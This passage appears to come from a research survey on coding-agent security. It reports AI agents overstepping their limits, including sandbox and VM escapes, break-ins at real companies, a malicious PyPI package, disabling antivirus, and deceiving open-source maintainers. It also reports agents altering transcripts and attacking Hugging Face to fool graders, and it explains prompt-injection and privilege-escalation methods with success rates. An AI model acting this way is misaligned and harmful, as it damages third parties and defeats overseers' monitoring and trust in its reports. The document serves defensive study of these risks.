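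*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, published in September 2026, reports less alarming results. It tested three coding agents on 45 tasks based on known flaws in Linux and Windows. The agents often crashed the kernel but failed to gain the precise control that an attack needs, a result similar to the broken sandboxes in the long SandboxEscapeBench runs. Differences in the models, the money spent or the strictness of the scoring may explain why OpenAI's result was different. A cautious interpretation is that kernel exploitation is still difficult for most agents, though not for the best ones.

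AI agents can escape from virtual machines as well. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits describes telling OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine on his Linux computer. It escaped three times, first through recently disclosed flaws in the host's kernel. After Dinaburg installed every update, it used published flaws whose fixes hadn't yet reached him or that nobody had classed as security problems. He then rebuilt the virtual machine software from its latest source code, and the model found several previously unknown flaws. The model worked for hours with little guidance, and Dinaburg mainly restarted the computer when it froze.

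This result comes from one researcher using one machine, and the model had again been told to escape. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) adds that Firecracker, a minimal kind of virtual machine, contained the agent to some extent. Still, SandboxEscapeBench relies on a virtual machine to keep models that escape their container away from real systems, and it does not cover escapes from the hypervisor. Using it to test a model as strong as GPT-5.6-Cyber probably requires stronger outer isolation than an ordinary virtual machine.

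## Logs, stored context and files the agent can write

Outside text can gain trust without anything escaping from a container, because scaffolds store much of what an agent reads and later put it back into a model's input. A developer who stops halfway through the leap-year repair wants to resume the next morning, so the scaffold reloads the session. When a session grows too long for the model to take in at once, the scaffold replaces the early part with a summary. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the scaffold gives the second one a briefing. When something breaks, the quickest way to find the fault is often to let the agent read the logs.

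The agent tends to trust these records because the system wrote them, but some of the text in them came from web pages, source files and strangers' requests.

### How a stranger's sentence becomes the user's

Suppose the date library's documentation contains a sentence that a stranger wrote to steer coding agents. When the agent opens the file, the scaffold passes the text to the model as a tool result. Developers train models to give tool results less weight than the user's messages, so the model has a fair chance of ignoring the sentence. The scaffold also saves the text in the transcript, marked as a tool result.

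A few hours later the session is too long, so the scaffold has a model summarise it. *Compaction Laundering* (2026), a study of how coding agents compress their own sessions, explains how the summary can misstate where text came from. Some scaffolds first turn the conversation into one plain document, with a text label before each passage to show whether it came from the user, the model or a tool. If the stranger's text contains a label of its own, the summary may report the sentence as something the user asked for. The scaffold then discards the original conversation, and the agent treats the summary as its memory.

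*Compaction Laundering* attributes this weakness to the scaffold, though researchers usually attribute it to the model. The paper seems right in this case, because the scaffold had a record of which messages were the user's and removed it before sending the messages to the summarising model. Four of the products in the study keep every message's type through the summary, so a tool's output never ends up in the user's role.

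### Text that rises a level

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, define this kind of failure more generally. They sort everything a model reads into three levels of authority:

tool < user < system-effective

The tool level holds what tools return, such as files and command output. The user level holds the user's messages and any task the scaffold presents as the user's request. The system-effective level holds whatever the scaffold places above the user's messages, such as a developer's standing instructions.

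For a piece of content c, let P(c) be the level at which it first enters the agent, and let Hₖ(c) be the level the scaffold gives it after rebuilding the model's input k times. Instruction privilege escalation occurs when:

Hₖ(c) > P(c)

P(c) never changes, but the model receives only Hₖ(c). Even a model that applies the three levels perfectly will therefore follow a stranger's instructions once the scaffold has moved the stranger's text to a higher level.

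Two trials with Codex, running GPT-5.5, show how much a message's level can matter. In both, project files contained an instruction to start a server with an obvious backdoor. In one trial, Codex read the server's code, recognised the danger and refused. In the other, the main agent passed the request to a subagent, a second agent that it can start for part of a job. Codex presents these tasks to the subagent as user messages, and the subagent started the server.

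The researchers then turned on automatic permission review, in which another model checks risky actions before they run. The reviewer rated the action as high risk but allowed it on the grounds that "the user explicitly approved this exact action", although the user had given no such approval.

The main experiment covered six coding agents and 13 harmful goals, such as leaking a credential, deleting a database or installing a backdoor. It allowed up to ten attempts per goal. All the hostile text started at the tool level, in project files, and the harmful code was not hidden. The table gives the results for text that reached the user level through a subagent, with no reviewer. It also includes the best result from three known kinds of prompt injection that stayed at the tool level.

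| Product and version | Model | Goals reached by ordinary injection | Goals reached by escalation | Escalation success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.210 | Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex 0.138.0 | GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI 0.50.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code 0.21.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
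| Kimi 0.36.0 | Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode 1.18.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

Once the text had reached the user level, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time on average. Most failures therefore happened earlier, when the main agent didn't pass the text on. Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code also offer automatic review, which blocked every ordinary injection, but escalation still achieved all 13 goals. Attacks on Claude Code succeeded slightly more often with the reviewer on, in 37.1% of attempts, but the difference means little with around 40 attempts in each mode.

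The comparison with ordinary injection is probably somewhat unfair. He and colleagues took the ordinary attacks from earlier papers but tailored their own to the products, with a less direct version for Claude Code, which may explain some of the gap. The two Codex trials are better evidence about the level itself, although they are a single example.

Text could also reach the system-effective level by becoming the standing instructions of a custom subagent. When these instructions described the harm openly, the attack reached its goal in 55 of 117 combinations of goal, product and permission mode, and Claude Code refused every time. When the instructions hid the harm, the attack reached every goal, with an average success rate of 80.3% per attempt. That average seems to exclude the earlier step of installing the subagent, which succeeded in 46.2% to 100% of trials, so the whole chain probably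 works less often. The results also suggest that hiding the harm made the attack much more effective at this level, especially against Claude Code.

Besides subagents, an attack can use a goal or task that the agent has stored. Many scaffolds let an agent set a goal, which the scaffold repeats until the agent has met it, or schedule a task for later, and both come back as user messages. The researchers tested four such routes in three products and reached all 13 attack goals through each. Two of the tests ran without a reviewer because the product doesn't show the reviewer the stored task, so it's unclear whether a reviewer would have stopped those attacks.

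Ordinary files can have the same effect. Claude Code loads the project file CLAUDE.md at the user level, and Codex does the same with AGENTS.md. Kimi and OpenCode load AGENTS.md at the system-effective level, which gives it more authority than it has in Codex. A coding agent can normally edit files in its project folder, and what it writes in one of these may be loaded as an instruction in the next session. The model that wrote it could be hijacked, misaligned, or well-behaved but mistaken about the task. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists changes to an agent's configuration among the common techniques in its investigations of OpenClaw.

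He and colleagues propose no fix. Other researchers have worked on how to keep a text's origin attached to it, a problem that isn't limited to coding agents.

### Logs that outsiders help to write

A stranger's words can reach an agent through the system's own logs. Web servers usually record failed requests, often including text that the visitor supplied. Companies now use agents to read telemetry, which includes these logs, performance measurements and traces of each request's path through the system. The agent looks for the cause of a fault and proposes a repair or carries it out.

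*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an outsider with no account and no inside knowledge could steer such agents. The attack caused errors whose records contained a false but plausible diagnosis and a harmful repair. The repair was to add an untrusted software source, return to a version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting. The researchers tried each of these three repairs on three applications, with two agent designs and two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), and ran each of the 36 combinations five times.

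Over the 180 trials, the agent adopted the attacker's repair 90% of the time on average. Another language model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand.

Ordinary prompt injections never worked, even in the configuration that had been easiest to attack. In just over half of those runs, the agent recognised the telemetry as malicious. The models had apparently learned to distrust commands in data, but a false explanation of a fault looks like the information an agent searches logs for. In one run, the agent added the server's exact version number to the false diagnosis, though the attacker hadn't supplied it. This would have made the proposal more convincing to a human reviewer.

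The attack by Pasquini and colleagues succeeded least often against a hotel booking application, at 82%. Outsiders could influence only the web addresses in the application's traces, and the system's address encoding garbled the text in them. The attack worked less often on GPT-4.1 (84%) than on GPT-4o (96%). Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how often the attack would work on a current agent.

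OpenClaw, a personal assistant, had a flaw that created the same opening. *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026), by the security firm Eye Security, describes how its researchers had trouble setting up the program and asked the agent to find the fault, which it did by reading its own logs. The researchers then noticed thousands of warnings in those logs, some containing text copied directly from outside programs that had tried to connect. Senders could include almost 14,800 characters without logging in. According to GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026), versions before 2026.2.13 recorded this text without neutralising it or limiting its length.

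Eye Security couldn't reliably get the agent to act on planted text. In its sandbox test, the agent flagged the text as a possible injection and took no harmful action. The firm still thought a more patient attacker might do better, which is reasonable given how much the wording mattered in the telemetry study. OpenClaw's own advisory, quoted in *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk* (Underhill, 2026), says the impact is limited for anyone who doesn't feed logs to a model. That is true, but people install OpenClaw partly to troubleshoot problems, which can involve having it read logs.

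OpenClaw had a related flaw that put outside text directly into its system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's input. It inserted the name of its working folder there without cleaning the name first. OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026) rates the flaw 8.6 out of 10. An attacker would have had to get OpenClaw to run in a folder with a specially chosen name, but folder names often come with other people's projects.

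Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield, a defence that removes outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent sees it. During setup, the program sends a recognisable string through the application's public interfaces and searches the telemetry for it to find where outside text can appear. In use, it replaces text in those places with neutral labels like "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one visitor caused fifty errors. Human operators keep the raw logs.

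No attack succeeded when the researchers repeated the trials with this defence, and they found no meaningful loss in the agents' ability to diagnose faults. The defence can miss any place that the setup didn't find, and it handles loosely structured records less well. It also wouldn't suit the leap-year repair, because an agent has to read a new date library's documentation to learn it, and all of that documentation is outside text, whereas it can usually diagnose a server without reading what a visitor typed.

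### A record mistaken for the program's own data

LangChain, a framework for building agents, saves its internal objects as text, with a marker that tells it to rebuild them later. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) explains that the saving functions didn't neutralise this marker when it appeared in users' data. When LangChain read the record back, it treated the data as one of its own objects, which could expose secrets. A careful model couldn't have prevented the harm, because the framework itself trusted the stored record.

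The flaw has a severity score of 9.3, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) reports that versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 fixed it. An attacker might not have needed to supply the data directly. PT Security's *Langchain · Langchain · CVE-2025-68664* says that a prompt injection could put the marker into a model's reply, which the application then saved. The program relied on a record's format to determine who had written it, as Pydantic AI did with message histories.

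### Transcripts as evidence

The poisoned logs in the telemetry study accurately recorded what the server had received, and they did harm because a model took that text as guidance. A log can also give a false account of what happened, which misleads anyone who relies on it, including people investigating an agent.

During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of their own work. METR reviewed about 1,300 of their transcripts and found clear alterations in at least 96, or just over 7%. All of these alterations were small tests and easy to spot. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher, because its automated search missed some cases, and it can't rule out subtler changes. It found no sign that an agent had managed to edit a transcript after the fact. Most transcripts are also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because containers were reset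 during the runs.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since METR got its transcripts from OpenAI. The graders and monitors may use a different record, or OpenAI may mean that no alteration changed a result. METR also reports that OpenAI's version of the test never had a model check how agents had obtained their answers, so no grader could have been misled about that. Until OpenAI explains which logs it means, it seems safer to assume that some transcripts contain false passages.

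Both organisations found that the agents' deception was mainly aimed at automated graders, with little or no sign that it was aimed at people. That is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims, but a false passage written for a grader can mislead a human reader just as well.

Two further problems affect METR's evidence. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. METR didn't notice these agents lying but isn't confident that it would have. The second problem is that agents could have changed the contents of their message board before OpenAI collected them on July 20, because they had gained administrator rights over the cluster that stored it a day earlier. METR considers it unlikely that they changed much, since it saw no successful edits and they had little reason to make any.

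### Labels that survive storage

To keep an agent from treating stored text as instructions, a system can label the text with its source and keep that label attached. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a memory system that assigns each text a trust level when storing it, based only on how the text arrived. The user's messages get a high level, while tool output, web pages and notes from other agents get a low one. Whoever stores a text can lower its level but can't raise it above their own. The level is easy to assign because nobody has to judge the text's content, but it doesn't show whether the text is true.

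The system has to record the origin of outside text before the agent's own summary or a trusted tool repeats it. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites a proof by Louck that no defence can reliably recover the origin afterwards from the text's content or its chain of sources. The paper recommends giving all of the user's messages, complete and in order, to whatever decides if the user authorised an action. *Compaction Laundering* suggests a simpler check for the summaries it studied. The scaffold still has the user's real messages in memory, so ordinary code can compare them with whatever the summary attributes to the user.

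A summary usually draws on several sources at once. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that a stored claim should have no more authority than the weakest source behind it. If a claim q rests on sources o₁ to oₙ, then:

authority(q) ≤ min(authority(o₁), …, authority(oₙ))

The system keeps each source and its trust level in separate fields and ignores any description the text contains of itself, so adding a statement to a note that the user confirmed its contents does not raise the note's trust level.

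*ClawMMU* (2026) uses a similar rule but also counts the model as a source of the lowest level, because injected text can influence anything the model writes. The agent may read such material but can't use it to justify an action unless the owner has approved it, either directly or in advance. In the leap-year repair, if the agent noted that the new library needs a different setting, it couldn't act on that note until the developer agreed. *PerMIT* (2026) shows untrusted stored text to the planning model only after the user has read and confirmed it.

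These designs should stop many attacks, but a developer who has to confirm dozens of notes a day will probably stop reading them. More lenient designs need a rule for what happens to a label when a model rewords or combines texts. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that labels can get lost then, but that treating everything derived from outside text as untrusted could prevent much of an agent's useful work. It calls for research into rules that avoid both problems.

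Briefings between agents also need labels. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, recommends that each message between agents record its sender, its receiver, the evidence it cites and whether anyone has verified it. In the Codex trial, such a label would have shown the reviewer that the request came from the main agent, so the reviewer would have had no reason to think the user had approved it.

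### Records the agent cannot change

Origin labels don't help much if the record itself is false, so something outside the agent's control has to write the record. In July, agents could change log files inside their own containers, but some of them concluded that these files weren't the authoritative record, and METR agreed. OpenAI is now extending its monitoring of accounts, networks and control systems across its research environments, and adding sensors on the machines that run the containers. If a transcript shows an agent reading a file while the network log shows it contacting another company, investigators know that something is wrong.

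*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that large systems store identifiers, labels and hashes, with pointers to the full text. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and it changes if the text does. The main reason is that full logs are expensive, but this practice would also keep strangers' words out of a log that another agent may read.

Hashes can reveal later changes to an entry, but they can't show that it was true when the system stored it. METR found no successful later edits, so the false passages it found had probably been there from the start, and their hashes would have matched. Investigators would have needed an independent record to compare them with.

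Keeping that second record independent also requires protecting the credentials of the systems that write it. On July 19, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's own monitoring sensors. Depending on what those credentials allow, an agent that holds them might be able to interfere with the records meant to show what it did.

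## What models do when internal systems let them

OpenAI's agents read the company's monitoring credentials without an attacker telling them to. If models often do such things on their own, every agent that can reach an internal endpoint that trusts its callers is a risk; if not, such an endpoint is dangerous mainly when someone hijacks an agent. Researchers have tried to measure how often models do this on their own by staging the situation and by searching records of past tests. They have found many cases but no reliable rate.

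### Irregular's simulated company

In March 2026, Irregular, a security firm that tests models for AI developers, published *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, which covers three experiments in a fictional company called MegaCorp. Irregular gave agents routine office jobs that a security control obstructed.

In the first experiment, a user asked a research system for the name of the next chief executive, which appeared only in a restricted report on the company wiki. A lead agent gave the task to an analyst agent, which replied that it had no access. The lead agent rejected this answer and became increasingly insistent. The analyst eventually found a secret key in the wiki's source code, used it to pose as an administrator, and read the report.

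The second experiment put an agent in charge of a backup server and asked it to download a file that was really malware. The antivirus program blocked the download. In the run that Irregular describes, the agent found an administrator's password in a script stored with its own tools and used it to turn off the antivirus program. In the third experiment, two agents wrote social media posts, and a user asked them to publish a system's login details. A filter blocked the post, and in some runs the agents disguised the password to get it past the filter.

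Irregular writes in its web summary of *Emergent Cyber Behavior* that "No one asked them to" and that the experiments involved no adversarial prompting. This is only partly true, because the second and third experiments began with a request from an attacker. In the third, the attacker falsely claimed that management had approved the post and that the company would lose money without it. Neither attacker told the agents to get around a security control, but the one in the third experiment was clearly trying to manipulate them.

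The first experiment had no attacker, but the lead agent's standing instructions included "Do not take no for an answer!" and told it to have its analysts work creatively around any obstacle. The backup agent was similarly told not to accept errors for any reason. These instructions don't mention security, and most employees given them wouldn't forge an administrator's login, but the wording encourages an agent to treat a refusal as a problem to solve. Irregular acknowledges that such wording contributes to the behaviour and says developers commonly use it to get more work out of agents. It reports no runs with neutral wording, so we can't tell how much difference the wording made.

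Irregular describes the models only as public ones from leading developers and doesn't give the number of runs. In its summary, it says the agents misbehaved in "a meaningful fraction of runs". According to the full report, the backup agent was highly likely to refuse once the antivirus program had blocked the file, and the agents in the third experiment refused in most runs. The experiments are good evidence that agents with ordinary tools can do these things, but not of how often they will.

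### Tests that reached real companies

Irregular also built the tests in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real companies. These were capture-the-flag exercises, like the one in which OpenAI's o1 found an open Docker interface. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents, involving six runs. In each incident, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

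Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, which couldn't find the flag on its fictional target and then came across a real company with nearly the same name. It broke in and took user data, and in one run it deleted a user's account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. One leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it recognised the company was real.

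The first review had missed some transcripts. In September, after searching roughly 481 million transcripts, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It tried to stop seven more times, and between attempts it looked for other ways to finish the task and broke into a stranger's machine. The wider search found nothing else as serious.

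Seven runs out of 481 million would be a tiny rate, but it would mean very little because many of those transcripts probably offered the model no way out and no reason to look for one. We'd want to know how often a model takes a way out when it has both, but the review doesn't provide that number.

The UK's AISI had a similar incident, but in its case the internet access was deliberate. On July 28, 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a security test. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the test's 122 runs. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) attributes 17 of these actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI tested seven models. The overall share of about 8% of runs is therefore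 a poor guide to how often any one model does this.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It set up a second account to pose as an independent reviewer, sent the maintainers deceptive emails, and, when someone publicly warned that the code was malware, denied it. AISI says the attempts failed and that it knows of no resulting harm.

AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity filters for the test, and according to the legal news service Out-Law, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they couldn't do online. Willison (2026) finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. That seems fair for the attempted break-ins, since the task was to break into something, but less so for the fake reviewer, because hacking exercises don't usually involve deceiving a project's volunteers. AISI is unsure how far the model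 recognised that the volunteers were real people.

### When a model treats access as permission

When Anthropic interrupted the transcript at various points to ask, Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that its target was a real company, but it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to be there. Its main reasons were that the company shared a name with the fictional target and that Opus 4.7 could reach the company's website from the exercise network. Opus 4.7 treated a system as a permitted target because it could reach that system from inside the exercise, much as internal endpoints trust a caller because the caller can reach them from inside the network.

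Anthropic then replayed parts of the transcripts with small changes to see what would have stopped the models. Opus 4.7 acted against the real site in about 69% of unedited replays. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice from the site that access wasn't permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and most of what remained was harmless reading. A firm message from the operator cut it to zero.

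Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When it was about to publish the package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said so from about 11% to 88%, but did not make it less likely to go ahead. It abandoned the plan only when a line in the output explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

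Reminders about the limits of the task lost much of their effect within three steps. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since reading it. An instruction at the start of a job that runs for thousands of steps may therefore have little effect by the end. However, these replays begin partway through a run that has already gone wrong, so a reminder may stay effective for longer in a run that hasn't.

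### Impossible tasks and what training rewards

Several of these runs went wrong after the model got stuck, and OpenAI found the same pattern on a much larger scale. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the test's targets can't be exploited in the intended way, though some of the 198 unsolved tasks may be solvable.

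Agents were also more likely to probe their sandboxes, and eventually to join the message board, when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Some had far larger reasoning budgets than customers can buy. The research model behind most of the attack had also been trained to be persistent. OpenAI says its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task.

Training seems to have made this worse. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the research model and found that probing of off-limits infrastructure had increased as training went on. In one task, an agent had to save a social media post with a particular update time, but the interface had no control for setting it. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take over the machine, and changed the time directly. The training system scored this as a success, so the model learned that such methods earn reward.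 Developers call it reward hacking when a model earns its reward in a way the task's designers didn't intend.

An Anthropic experiment offers some support for OpenAI's explanation. Anthropic built a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack, with flaws that were deliberately easy to exploit, to test whether models were willing to carry it out. None of the eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This result comes from one altered model in one scenario.

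Anthropic also thinks it made Mythos 5 worse by removing early training exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks a task, and now calls this a mistake. It had trained one version with the exercises and one without. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released it. In a later comparison from a shared starting point, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

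### Harness failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had good reason to think everything they reached was part of the simulation, since their instructions said they had no internet access. By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to an operational failure and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In September, the company wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

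The best evidence for the change of view concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise a real system, but it rarely did so during the attack. The model also admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic described its answer as a private note (27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise). That effect is small, and Anthropic found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

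One of Anthropic's automated monitors made the same mistake as the company. When it had access to Mythos 5's reasoning, it treated the claim that everything was simulated as true and flagged only about 1% of the actions, compared with about half when it didn't have the reasoning.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stays closer to Anthropic's original position. It attributes the incidents to the supply chain for evaluations rather than to four separate model failures, because all four happened in environments from one partner. That explains how the models got onto the internet, but they behaved quite differently from one another there. Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to quit, and the research model eventually stopped by itself, while Mythos 5 was preparing a second malicious package when its session ended. The research model's decision to stop may have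 been luck, because when Anthropic replayed its transcript from the moment it recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

OpenAI accepted that its agents were misaligned but described the incident as "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", meaning a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that diverted them. The message board was certainly unusual, but impossible tasks are much less so. They made up a sizeable part of the test, and a model had also failed to reach or solve its intended target in at least three of Anthropic's four incidents. OpenAI itself says that faulty tools and subtle configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every training task has a solution, and ordinary jobs also involve broken tools and missing permissions.

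The "operational failure" explanation also fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. Anthropic's instructions described the network incorrectly and set no limits on where to look. According to METR, OpenAI clearly instructed each agent to use only one specified flaw in its target and said that other approaches would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked hard to get around it.

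### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI says its agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks. METR, which read many of the same transcripts, thinks most of the agents wanted to learn how to fool an automated grader. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could already produce the correct answer to any task. But they thought the grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly, so they hoped to find out at Hugging Face how it worked.

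METR had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the grader or get its source code, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Most agents expressed both motives, with 97 of the 100 showing at least some interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail and says the two motives were often hard to separate.

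METR's account is more convincing, because agents that already had the answers had little need to steal them. It also makes the attack look more pointless, since the grader they were guarding against didn't exist and they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Both accounts describe reward hacking, but they suggest different precautions. Keeping solutions off the internet would have removed only part of the reason for the attack.

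METR's classifier also found that 25 of the 100 agents joined because another agent had assigned them to, and 21 because they wanted to help their peers. Of the 533 agents active on the board during that period, more than 90% joined the attack. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In all the transcripts it searched, METR found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

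A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another blocked a plan to email a dataset's owner on the grounds that it was social engineering. So the models could apply ethical limits but seldom applied them to the attack itself.

### How far this applies to ordinary work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from security tests, in which the models had instructions to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody tells them to carry out a cyberattack, but its own simulations give some reason to doubt this.

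After the incidents, Anthropic built two kinds of simulated task that a model couldn't complete within the rules. One was a capture-the-flag exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. The other was ordinary technical work, such as software and data engineering, that a model couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The table shows how often each model broke the rules.

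| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but in Anthropic's own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried more often. The sandbox tests and the hacking exercises also rank the models differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking exercises, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the other. The sandbox results matter more for internal endpoints, because a coding agent that can't finish its job is much more common than one told to hack a company.

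These percentages are probably higher than the rates in real work, because an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour and every sandbox task left the model no permitted way to succeed. In the hacking exercises, models took severely harmful actions only after correctly concluding that the environment, or at least the people in it, was fake. Models may have had the same suspicion about a company called MegaCorp. It's hard to know what they would do in an environment they believed was real, although Mythos 5 has mistaken the real internet for a simulation.

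OpenAI tested how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. Its most encouraging finding is that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the production instructions and scaffold that its customers use. This and Irregular's urgent prompts both suggest that much of the behaviour depends on how a developer sets up the agent. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't give the starting rate, so the remaining risk could be anything from negligible to about one run in a hundred. It also changed the instructions and the scaffold together, so we can't tell which helped.

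The cases from everyday work are mostly anecdotes. Irregular mentions a coding agent that hit a password prompt in February 2026 while trying to stop a web server and found another way to get administrator rights. It also cites a model that collected access tokens from its environment, including one it had identified as another user's. Anthropic wrote in April that Mythos Preview "can sometimes employ concerning actions to work around obstacles to task success". To calculate a rate, a developer would have to count how often its customers' agents were blocked but had an unguarded way around the obstacle, and how often they used it.

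## Defences that do not depend on location

Nobody knows how often a model will misuse an internal service, so it makes sense to build services that are safe even when a model can reach them. A service that checks who is making each request, and what that caller is allowed to do, is no less safe when an agent is added to the same network.

The idea dates back to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object, even while starting up or recovering from a fault. This requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the caller's permissions may have changed. Another principle, least privilege,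 gives each program and user only the permissions needed for the job. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to investigate when somebody misuses a permission.

They also recommended refusing access unless a rule allows it, which they called a fail-safe default. A forgotten rule then locks out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a forgotten entry in a blocklist, like the one Pydantic AI's maintainers missed, lets an outsider in and may go unnoticed. The principle of least common mechanism is to share as little as possible between users, because every shared component is a potential path between them, as OpenAI's package proxy turned out to be.

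Zero trust, described in the NIST guide by Rose and colleagues, applies similar principles to a company's network. A request from inside the network must meet the same requirements as one from outside, and permission to use one resource doesn't carry over to another. A policy engine decides whether to allow a connection, and an enforcement point in front of the resource opens or blocks it. The decision can depend on the caller's identity, the state of its device and its recent behaviour.

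The guide is looser than Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which requires a check for each access. It allows systems to grant access per session, based on a check made "sometime recently". Rose and colleagues do want systems to re-check callers during a session, but they leave the frequency to each organisation. The difference matters for agents because an agent can make thousands of requests in a session, while a person may open only a few files.

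### Official guidance on agents

NIST is still working out how to apply these principles to agents. In a draft concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose building on existing standards. These include OAuth, which issues tokens with limited permissions, and SPIFFE, which gives each running program a cryptographic identity so that services can recognise it without relying on its network address. They also want to link each agent to a particular user, so that someone remains accountable for what it does.

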